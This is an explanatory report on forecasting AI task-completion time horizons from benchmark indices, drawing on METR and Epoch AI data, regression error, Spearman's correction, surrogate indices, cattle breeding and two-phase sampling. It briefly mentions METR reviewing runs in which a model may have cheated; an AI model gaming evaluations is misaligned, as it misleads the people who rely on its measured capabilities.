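# Correlation-based forecasting: predicting a hard-to-measure capability from an easier one

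## What it means to forecast a capability through a proxy

Correlation-based forecasting estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from an easier one that tends to move with it. Physicians use blood pressure to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, and cattle breeders choose young bulls by traits that correlate with the milk yield of their future daughters. People who follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem, because some of the abilities they most want to know about take weeks to test or have no test at all, while standard tests give scores almost immediately.

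Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google published the model's scores on a range of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) the same day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects such results, lists the model at 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 31% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Epoch also combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gives Gemini 3 Pro 153. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did not publish the model's time horizon until 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the release, when it added Gemini 3 Pro to its running page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

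In this case the time horizon is the target, the capability one wants to know about, and the ECI is the proxy, the easier quantity that correlates with it. To get from one to the other a forecaster needs a link, a rule that converts a proxy value into a target value. The forecaster fits the link to a calibration set, which here consists of the older models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, which starts from the AECI, a version of the index to which Anthropic adds its own internal benchmarks, fits the logarithm of the horizon as a straight line in the index:

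log₂(horizon) = a + b × ECI

The constants a and b are the values that bring the line closest to the calibration set. If b were 0.2, for instance, a score five points higher on the index would correspond to twice the horizon. Before METR's measurement was available, Epoch AI used this method to estimate from Gemini 3 Pro's score that its horizon was about 4.9 hours, according to the online magazine Aigazine.

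That figure was a nowcast, because the system already existed and its proxy value had been estimated. That estimate has its own error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the model's ECI at about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the illustrative slope of 0.2, the width of that interval alone would correspond to a factor of 2.6 in the horizon.

Forecasting for a future date is harder because a model that hasn't been trained yet has no ECI score. The forecaster has to project the index forward and then apply the link, so the forecast includes the errors of both steps. METR researcher David Rein said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that METR would love to make good forecasts but that this is very hard, partly because new methods of building AI can change the trends. He said that much of METR's work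 is closer to nowcasting, and that even there its staff disagree about how good current systems are.

Both of these routes are indirect because they rely on a proxy and a link. A direct forecast uses only past measurements of the target. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made one by extending the trend in measured horizons. Cotra's median guess for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

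### How evaluators measure a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the longer ones. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average.

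AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. For each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so these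 two horizons also imply a success rate of roughly 20% on tasks of nearly four hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, and METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. People often mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own. Aigazine, for example, described it as how many hours a model can keep going on complicated tasks. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

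Much of the expense is human time. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two suites with longer tasks succeeded. Rein roughly recalled that the attempts for the main suite cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Longer tasks require more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. Four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert work.

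For each new model, METR then has to choose the software that gives the model its tools, launch six runs per task, restart whatever breaks, and have several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases because its staff is limited.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these long tasks and used estimates for the rest. The best model in the update, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Changing the tasks also moved the estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In a note from the same month, METR (2026) put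 the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because METR's analysis treats the human times as exact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts and that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times in the calculation, which widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error in the human times would matter more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

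Nguyen and Fithian raise another problem, which is the use of human time as the unit. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increases as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so they consider a jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A straight line fitted across both ranges may therefore fit neither well.

Until November 2026, METR's page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, a limit that made its 2026 figures very uncertain. METR then raised the limit by adding far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. But METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the capabilities that matter for AI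 research and development are getting harder to measure.

Noise of this size matters more when the models being compared are close. Statisticians call the share of a measurement's variance that comes from real differences, rather than noise, its reliability. An error of a factor of two hardly matters when comparing GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, with Opus 4.5, at over 5 hours, but it can exceed the difference between two rival models from the same month. METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

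### What a correlation leaves unexplained

The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a straight line doesn't help with prediction. Its square, R², is the share of the target's variance that the line accounts for. Forecasters tend to quote R², but the accuracy of their forecasts depends on the residual error, which is the scatter of the target around the line that remains even when the proxy is known exactly. As a fraction of the target's standard deviation, the residual error is √(1 − R²), which shrinks slowly as the correlation strengthens.

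The last column of the table expresses this in terms of time horizons, for a hypothetical calibration set in which horizons are typically a factor of 8, or three doublings, from the middle.

| Correlation (r) | R² | Share of original spread left | Typical error if the original spread is a factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 71% | factor of 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% | factor of 2.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 24% | factor of 1.7 |

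A correlation of 0.7, which would count as strong in much of social science, removes less than a third of the uncertainty, measured as standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 in magnitude between the logarithm of a task's human time and the average success rate of AI models on it. That is an R² of 0.83, which still leaves about 41% of the spread in success rates. Aigazine reported an R² of 0.92 for the relationship behind the 4.9-hour estimate, which leaves 28% of the spread.

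Such figures depend heavily on which cases are in the calibration set. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose a link has r = 0.97 over a set with the spread assumed in the table, so that its residual error is about 0.73 of a doubling. Among contemporary models whose horizons have a spread of only one doubling, the same line with the same residual error has a correlation of 0.68. The error is no larger, but the easy comparisons between very different models are gone, so a forecaster who wants to rank this month's releases should expect much less from the link than 0.97 suggests.

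Residual error can also understate how wrong a forecast is. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in measured horizons are highly correlated between models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. This shared error shifts the whole line without adding scatter around it, so the line may predict METR's next published number quite well even though the prediction and the published number are both off by the same factor from what a better suite would give.

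### Why two quantities move together

Sometimes the proxy causes the target. Training with more computing power makes models more capable, and forecasters have used computing power to predict benchmark scores. A causal proxy is useful because forecasters may know in advance how it is planned to change, and the prediction should still hold when someone changes it deliberately. Whether the proxy causes the target also affects how far one can extrapolate. Rein described the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that an AI system faces a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each unit of time a task would take a human. If so, greater task length causes more failures, and the relation should extend to tasks longer than any in the suite. METR found that its logistic curve fitted better than the exponential curve Ord's idea implies, but Rein did not think this settled the matter, because mixing different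 kinds of task could obscure the pattern.

The target can also cause the proxy. A warm room makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, so the reading is an excellent guide to the room's temperature. Holding the bulb in a warm hand also raises the mercury, but it doesn't warm the room. A proxy of this type predicts the target well as long as nobody interferes with the proxy.

The most likely explanation for correlations between benchmarks is a common cause. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation (a correlation between the orders in which two tests place the models) of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and only slightly lower, 0.68, across categories. Bigger training runs and better methods raise many scores together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension of general capability dominates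 the data. This is why an index built on science questions and puzzles can predict performance on long software tasks. But the prediction holds only for changes that come through the common cause. A developer who trains a model narrowly on questions like those in a benchmark will raise its score but may not change its time horizon on software tasks. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is a smaller pattern that remains after the general dimension is removed, so some of the error in predicting one score from another probably reflects real differences between developers' models.

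A correlation can also arise because one quantity is part of the other. *How to game the METR plot* shows that accuracy on HCAST alone tracks METR's time horizons. HCAST is the largest of the task suites from which METR computes those horizons, so some agreement was guaranteed. If a total is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, each part correlates with the total at 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though it carries no information about the other part. Such a proxy can still be useful if the part is easy to measure and its weight in the total stays the same. Testing whether it predicts anything beyond itself requires correlating it with the rest of the total.

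A proxy can predict a capability without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. But the relation in the calibration set must also hold in the new case. Forecasters usually check this with a backtest, fitting the method to early data and scoring it on later data. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar check in reverse on the relation between time horizon and release date. When they used only models from 2023 onwards and left out the shortest tasks, they found a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period since 2019. The older data thus supported a steady doubling time of about seven months. By September 2025, however, Rein thought, with low confidence, that a doubling time of four months had been the better predictor since 2024.

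## When the indirect forecast is the more accurate one

A forecaster who knows both the trend in past time horizons and how the ECI relates to the horizon could use either to forecast the next model's horizon. To choose the forecast with the smaller expected error, the forecaster needs to know what contributes to the error in each.

### The parts of the error

Write the target as

Y = a + bX + e

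where X is the proxy, a and b are the true constants of the link, and e is the amount by which one system's true target value departs from the line. The forecaster has only estimates of a and b, from the calibration set, and an estimate of X, which is either a noisy score or a projection. Marking estimates with a hat, the forecast is â + b̂X̂, and subtracting it from Y gives

error = b(X − X̂) + e + [(a − â) + (b − b̂)X̂]

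If these pieces are unrelated to one another, their variances (the averages of their squares) add up:

variance of the indirect forecast = b² × variance of the error in the proxy value + residual variance + variance of the fitted line

At the illustrative slope of 0.2, an error of two points in the index score becomes an error of 0.4 of a doubling in the time horizon. The residual variance stays the same however many systems the calibration set contains. The variance of the fitted line shrinks as the set grows, but it also depends on where the new system lies:

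variance of the fitted line = σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here n is the number of calibration systems, x̄ is their average proxy value, and σ² is the variance of the measured targets around the line, including measurement noise. Statisticians call the quantity in square brackets the leverage. Its 1/n part reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the rest reflects uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope has little effect on forecasts near the centre of the calibration set, but the effect grows with distance from it. *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, in Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives the same expression with an extra 1 in the bracket to account for the scatter of the new case itself.

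A direct forecast has a similar error, but it predicts the target from time instead of from the proxy. The target may depart from its trend, and the trend line itself is uncertain. The indirect forecast is more accurate whenever its total variance is lower than the direct forecast's.

### When the proxy adds nothing

Suppose an evaluator measures a target at times 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with noise of standard deviation s, and fits a straight line to forecast its value at time 7. The average time is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. Time 7 is 4 units from the average, so the leverage is 1/5 + 16/10 = 1.8. The forecast's standard error from noise is therefore √1.8 × s, or about 1.34s. This is already larger than the standard error of a single measurement at time 7, which is s.

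Now suppose the forecaster has a proxy that rises by the same amount every period, and fits the link on the same five points. Every distance in the leverage formula is multiplied by the same constant, in both the numerator and the denominator, so the leverage is again 1.8. The two methods also give the same forecast for every date, because a linear function of a proxy that is linear in time is itself linear in time. If the proxy might not keep rising at its old pace, that uncertainty adds error to the indirect forecast.

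To do better, the forecaster needs information that the five dates don't contain. If theory or another data set fixes the slope, the five points only have to fix the height of the line, so the leverage falls to 0.2 and the error falls from 1.34s to 0.45s. Variation across systems also helps. With 20 calibration systems and a new one whose proxy value is one standard deviation above their average, the leverage is 1/20 + 1/19, or about 0.10, and the line's error is 0.32 times the scatter around it. The leverage rises to 0.26 for a system two standard deviations above the average, where a record-breaking model might be.

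Comparing 5 points with 20 is a little unfair to the direct forecast, though, because a forecaster could also fit a time trend to 20 systems. If developers had released them at even intervals, the leverage for the next one would be 0.22. The proxy can then still help by explaining why systems released at about the same time differ.

The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Variances are in squared doublings of the time horizon. Measurement noise and the scatter of true horizons around the link each have a standard deviation of half a doubling. Models' index scores also scatter around the index's own time trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, equivalent to another half a doubling. The variance of true horizons is therefore 0.50 around their time trend (0.25 + 0.25), compared with 0.25 around the link. The new model's score has a standard error of two points, roughly what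 Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro implies. The example treats the older scores as exact and sets the leverage of the link at 0.2.

| Source of error | Direct, 5 systems, two periods ahead | Direct, 20 systems, next release | Indirect, proxy projected | Indirect, proxy score available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value | – | – | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Scatter of true horizons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
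| Fitted line | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variance | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Typical error | factor of 2.6 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having more systems, which also improves the direct forecast. If the forecaster has to project the proxy from its own trend, the indirect forecast is practically no better than the direct one, because the projected score is the time trend in another form. The proxy helps once the new model has a score on it, because that score shows whether the model is ahead of the trend or behind it. Even then the gain is modest, though an exact score would cut the total to 0.35.

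Hyndman and Athanasopoulos distinguish ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available in advance, from ex-post forecasts, which use the predictors' actual later values. If the ex-post forecasts are good and the ex-ante ones are poor, the problem is in forecasting the proxy. They warn that forecasting the predictors is often harder than forecasting the target directly. *9.3 Forecasting*, a continuation of the textbook, predicts daily electricity demand from temperature, assuming for illustration that the next 14 days will all be 26 degrees. Prediction intervals for such scenarios leave out uncertainty about the temperature, so they are too narrow for anyone who has to rely on a weather forecast.

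A projected proxy becomes useless when the projection's error variance exceeds the proxy's own variance, because the proxy's average value is then the better input. Using the average gives an error of b² times the proxy's variance, while using the projection gives an error of b² times the projection's error variance. For a proxy that grows steadily, the relevant variance is the variance around its trend. In 1983 the economist Richard Ashley proposed an index for judging whether forecasts of macroeconomic variables are good enough to use as inputs, and *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) adds formal tests. A forecaster doesn't need to project the proxy if its current value predicts the target several periods from now.

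### A noisy target makes a good proxy look poor

Some of the scatter in a calibration set is real, and some comes from errors in measuring the target. In the table's example, each accounts for half. A forecaster who compared the link's predictions with measured horizons would put its residual variance at 0.50, but its residual variance against true horizons is only 0.25.

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect on correlations more than a century ago. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula:

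observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a proxy has a true correlation of 0.9 with the target and a reliability of 0.95, but the target's reliability is only 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or 0.62. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the proxy leaves 78% of the target's standard deviation unexplained, when a noise-free proxy would leave 44%.

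Biologists seem to have made this mistake on a large scale. Cells build proteins from messenger RNA (mRNA) copied from their genes, and studies typically found that differences in mRNA levels explained 30–50% of the differences in protein levels. Many researchers inferred that later steps in the cell must control the rest. Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, compared 24 studies of budding yeast. Two studies of mRNA typically correlated with each other at only 0.62, and two studies of protein at 0.57. With that much noise, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.60. The typical observed correlation was 0.54, so noise could explain most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Dividing 0.54 by the ceiling to correct for noise gives about 0.91, and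 a fuller model, which also allowed for missing data, gave 0.93. When Csárdi and colleagues averaged more and more repeated measurements for 549 genes with at least eight of each kind, the share of variance explained rose from 33% to 72%, which supports the same conclusion.

The yeast data also show how easy it is to overestimate reliability. Repeated measurements within one study correlated at 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein, far higher than measurements from different studies, because each laboratory repeated its own systematic errors. Rerunning an AI model on the same tasks likewise does not reveal any error that comes from the task suite.

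Correcting a correlation for noise is risky when there are few data points or the reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a small simulation with values typical of psychological tests of self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them were above 1, the maximum possible correlation. A forecaster with a dozen calibration systems shouldn't put much weight on a corrected correlation. The correction formula is still a good reason not to reject a proxy for failing to match a noisy target.

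Noise in the proxy also flattens the slope of the fitted line. Csárdi and colleagues found that protein levels rise much more steeply with mRNA than ordinary regression had suggested. The flattened slope is right for predicting a new case whose proxy score is as noisy as those used to fit the line, but it is too shallow for a case with a much more accurate score.

### When the proxy beats a measurement of the target

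For an estimate of the true target, the target's own noise is irrelevant once the link is in place. What matters is how well the observed proxy correlates with the true target, and only one of the two reliabilities affects that:

accuracy of the proxy = true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy)

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) likewise splits a proxy's quality in experiments on online services into its underlying correlation with the long-term effect and the noise in the short-term measurement. A direct measurement's correlation with the true value is the square root of the target's reliability. In the example above, the proxy correlates with the true value at 0.9 × √0.95, or 0.88, while one direct measurement correlates with it at √0.5, or 0.71. The indirect estimate is therefore more accurate, even though the proxy's observed correlation with the target is only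 0.62.

The indirect forecast could also be more accurate for time horizons. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings, or a variance of 0.86. The nowcast in the table has a variance of 0.51. On those hypothetical figures, an estimate of the model's true horizon from the index would have been more accurate on average than METR's measurement. The real advantage would be smaller, because a link fitted to METR's results also reflects any error that comes from the task suite. For older models, whose horizons METR could measure to within half a doubling, the measurement would be much more accurate.

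Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, tested an indirect estimate against a direct one with data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s a randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers then followed their employment for nine years. The direct comparison shows that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. For the indirect estimate, Athey and colleagues used 13,725 people at three other sites to fit a link from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt to average employment over the nine years. Applying the link to the first six quarters in Riverside gave 6.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6. (The paper's abstract puts the reduction in standard errors at 35%, which is less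 than these two figures imply.)

The indirect estimate can be more precise because a person's later employment depends on many events unrelated to the programme. Those events add noise to the direct comparison, while a predicted outcome leaves them out. But the indirect estimate is reliable only if the programme affects later employment entirely through the early outcomes in the link. With only the first quarter's outcomes, the indirect estimate was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which is precise but badly wrong. When Athey and colleagues tested the assumption, being in the programme still strongly predicted long-run employment among people with the same first-quarter outcomes. With six quarters of outcomes, they could no longer detect this. They did find a small difference in the link between Riverside and the other sites, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

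The link was essential. Reporting only the programme's average effect over the first six quarters would have given 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the effect faded over time.

### Indirect selection in animal breeding

Breeders face the same choice when they decide which trait to select on. A breeder wants to know an animal's breeding value, the genetic merit it can pass on, but can observe only its performance. Heritability (h²) is the share of variance in an observed trait that comes from differences in breeding value, so it serves the same function as reliability. An infection that a cow gets from a dirty stall is a real illness, but it is noise to the breeder because the cow's daughters won't inherit it.

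Walsh (2016) writes the improvement from one round of selection as

response = i × accuracy × σ_A

where σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values and i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the chosen parents stand above the average. The accuracy is the correlation between the breeder's measure and the breeding value for the target trait. If the breeder selects on the target itself, the accuracy is h_target. If the breeder selects on a proxy, it is r_A × h_proxy, where r_A is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the two traits' breeding values. *Lecture 6*, from the geneticist Bruce Walsh's course notes, takes the ratio of the two responses, which in this report's terms is

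indirect response / direct response = (i_proxy × r_A × h_proxy) / (i_target × h_target)

At equal selection intensity, selecting on the proxy works better than selecting on the target when r_A × h_proxy exceeds h_target. This is the condition from the previous section with heritabilities in place of reliabilities. Spearman's correction has a similar counterpart in genetics. *Waterlogging Tolerance at Germination in Field Pea* calculates a genetic correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities, which assumes that the non-genetic influences on the two traits are unrelated. *Development of whole-genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of wheatgrass, gives the full formula, which includes a term for environments that push both traits in the same direction. Two AI benchmarks with overlapping tasks would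 need a similar term because their errors would be positively correlated.

Mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, is a standard case. Farmers record it as present or absent, and not always consistently. It raises the number of somatic cells (mostly immune cells) in the milk, which laboratories can count easily. Breeders use the logarithm of that count, the somatic cell score. Thompson-Crispi, Atalla and colleagues (2014), in *Bovine Mastitis*, put heritability at 0.02 to 0.10 for mastitis resistance and about 0.17 for the cell score, with a genetic correlation of 0.7 between the two. More recently, *Integrative analysis of GWAS, Bayesian fine-mapping, Mendelian randomization and colocalization* also estimated the cell score's heritability at 0.17.

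The accuracy of selecting on the cell score is then 0.7 × √0.17, or 0.29. If the heritability of mastitis is 0.02, direct selection has an accuracy of 0.14, and the proxy gives twice the response. At a heritability of 0.10, the direct accuracy is 0.32, and the proxy gives about 9% less response. The two methods give equal responses at a heritability of 0.083. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* cites lower averages from an earlier review, 0.11 for the cell count and 0.04 for mastitis. With the same genetic correlation, these averages would reduce the proxy's advantage to 16%.

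The result is very sensitive to the genetic correlation, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Methods to detect selection history in a population under ongoing directional selection* simulated a target with a heritability of 0.05 and a correlated trait with a heritability of 0.1. At a genetic correlation of 0.7, the formula gives an indirect response that is 99% of the direct one. At 0.4, which the paper describes as more realistic, it gives 57%. For wheat performance under reduced fertilisation, *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat* compared direct selection under that regime with indirect selection under full fertilisation. Indirect selection was clearly better for only one of 24 traits, by 18%, mainly because that trait had a much lower heritability under reduced fertilisation. Even for that trait, the estimated genetic correlation was 1.05, and a true correlation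 cannot exceed 1.

Researchers disagree about how well selection on cell scores has worked in practice. Thompson-Crispi and colleagues cite experiments in sheep and cattle in which lines bred for low scores had less mastitis, but caution that the score mainly picks up infections without visible symptoms. *Alternative Traits for Genetic Evaluation of Mastitis Based on Lifetime Merit* reports that selection for a low average cell count does not reduce mastitis. National breeding programmes give the cell score a low weight and also select for milk yield, so they are not a clean test of the formula. *Genome-Wide Association Study for Milk Somatic Cell Score in Holstein Friesian Cows* notes that cows with genes for high yield tend to be more susceptible to mastitis, so selection for milk works against selection for healthy udders.

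The proxy's advantage also depends on how many measurements of the target the breeder has. Bulls don't give milk, so breeders judge them by their daughters. Walsh gives the accuracy of an average over n daughters as √(n/(n + a)), where a = (4 − h²)/h². Taking a heritability of 0.04 for mastitis, 0.17 for the cell score and a genetic correlation of 0.7, the accuracies are:

| Daughters per bull | Selecting on mastitis | Selecting on cell score |
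|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

As the number of daughters per bull grows, the accuracy of direct selection approaches 1, while that of the proxy cannot exceed the genetic correlation of 0.7. Above about 50 daughters, the breeder in this example should switch to recording mastitis itself. A proxy is most valuable when direct measurements are scarce and noisy. Nordic countries have selected directly for disease resistance for more than 35 years, and Thompson-Crispi and colleagues report that France and Canada have since introduced national evaluations for clinical mastitis.

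### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster who has both a direct and an indirect forecast can average them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the standard method to a 1969 paper by the economists John Bates and Clive Granger. Let V_D and V_I be the error variances of the direct and indirect forecasts, and let C be the covariance of their errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The weight on the indirect forecast that minimises the error is

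w = (V_D − C) / (V_D + V_I − 2C)

and the direct forecast gets the remaining 1 − w. The combined variance is

(V_D × V_I − C²) / (V_D + V_I − 2C)

With the right weights, a combination of the two forecasts has an error variance no larger than that of the better forecast. A weighted average with both weights positive can beat both forecasts when the correlation between their errors is lower than the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. At exactly that ratio, the worse forecast gets no weight. Above it, the worse forecast gets a negative weight, which makes sense only if the forecaster knows the correlation very accurately.

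In the table of hypothetical time-horizon forecasts, the direct forecast from 20 systems has a variance of 0.66, and the indirect forecast from an available score has a variance of 0.51. Their errors are correlated for two reasons. If the new model is unusually good at long tasks for its index score, both forecasts will be too low, which contributes 0.25 to the covariance. Both lines are also fitted to the same 20 noisy horizons, which contributes roughly another 0.10. The correlation is then about 0.60, below the limit of 0.88. The best mixture gives about two-thirds of the weight to the indirect forecast and has a variance of 0.46, which is 10% lower than that of the indirect forecast alone. The mixture is more accurate because it pulls a noisy index score part of the way back towards the index's own trend.

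A forecaster who wrongly assumed independent errors would choose a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.66. The actual variance would still be about 0.46, but the formula would give 0.29, so the forecaster would report a typical error of a factor of 1.45 when the real one was 1.6. Ignoring the correlation barely affects the forecast but makes the stated uncertainty much too small.

Equal weights would do nearly as well here, with a variance of 0.47. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025), which combines 16 models of emergency department demand, describes equal weights as often very hard to beat. Estimating good weights requires a long record of past errors, and getting them exactly right usually helps only a little. With only a few past forecasts, equal weights are a sensible default unless one forecast is clearly much worse.

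The same method works for any number of forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general solution in terms of the full table of error variances and covariances. The method assumes each forecast is right on average. If progress speeds up and both the trend and the link give horizons that are too short, every ordinary average of them will also be too short.

A nowcast remains useful after the evaluator publishes a measurement, because the two can be combined. Suppose the nowcast has a variance of 0.51 and the measurement is as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, with a variance of 0.86. If their errors were unrelated, the best weighted average would give the nowcast 63% of the weight and have a variance of 0.32, lower than that of either figure. The gain would be smaller if the task suite introduced errors common to both.

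## What a cheaper measurement buys

A proxy that is less accurate than a direct measurement can still be the better choice, because one direct measurement may cost as much as dozens of proxy measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays a minimum of $50 an hour. If half the attempts fail, as they have on METR's longer tasks so far, and failures take as long as successes, each completed baseline would cost about $16,000.

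An evaluator can reuse a baseline for every later model, so most further expense comes when models outgrow the tasks. By then, a single task can change the estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

### Many cheap measurements and a few costly ones

Survey statisticians have long had a method for dividing a budget between a cheap measurement and a costly one. They call it two-phase or double sampling, and *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling* (2022) describes it as cost-effective and in extensive use. The surveyor draws N cases at random and measures the proxy on all of them, then picks n of those cases at random and measures the target on them too. These n cases are the calibration set. The surveyor fits a line to them, with slope b, and estimates the target's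 average as

estimate = ȳₙ + b × (x̄_N − x̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ is the average target value in the n cases, x̄ₙ is their average proxy value, and x̄_N is the average proxy value in all N. If the n cases happen to have unusually low proxy values, their target values are probably low too, and the second term corrects for this. The variance of the estimate is

variance = S² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

where S² is the variance of the target from case to case and r is its correlation with the proxy. The proxy accounts for a share r² of the target's variance, and that part averages out over all N cases. The rest averages out only over the n cases with a target measurement. The formula treats the slope as known. PNNL's *Collaborative Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from a US national laboratory, adds a term for the error in the slope, which can matter when n is small.

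Let R be the price of a target measurement divided by the price of a proxy measurement. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

n/N = √[(1 − r²) / (r² × R)]

Suppose a company wants to know the average mark that experts would give an AI agent's research reports. An expert charges $100 to mark a report, and an automated grader costs $2.50 per report. Expert marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the grader's marks. If the company spends its whole $10,000 budget on experts, they can mark 100 reports, and the average has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2.0 points.

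With two-phase sampling, R is 40, so n/N should be √[0.36/(0.64 × 40)], or 0.119. The budget then covers about 82 expert marks, for $8,200, and 720 automated ones, for $1,800. The variance is

400 × (0.36/82 + 0.64/720) = 2.11

which gives a standard error of 1.45 points. Experts working alone would have to mark about 190 reports, for $19,000, to match it.

Suppose the experts give their 82 reports an average of 61, while the automated grader gives the same reports an average of 70 and all 720 reports an average of 73. With a slope of 0.8, the estimate is 61 + 0.8 × (73 − 70), or 63.4. The automated marks average nine points higher than the experts' on the same reports, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the difference between the two automated averages.

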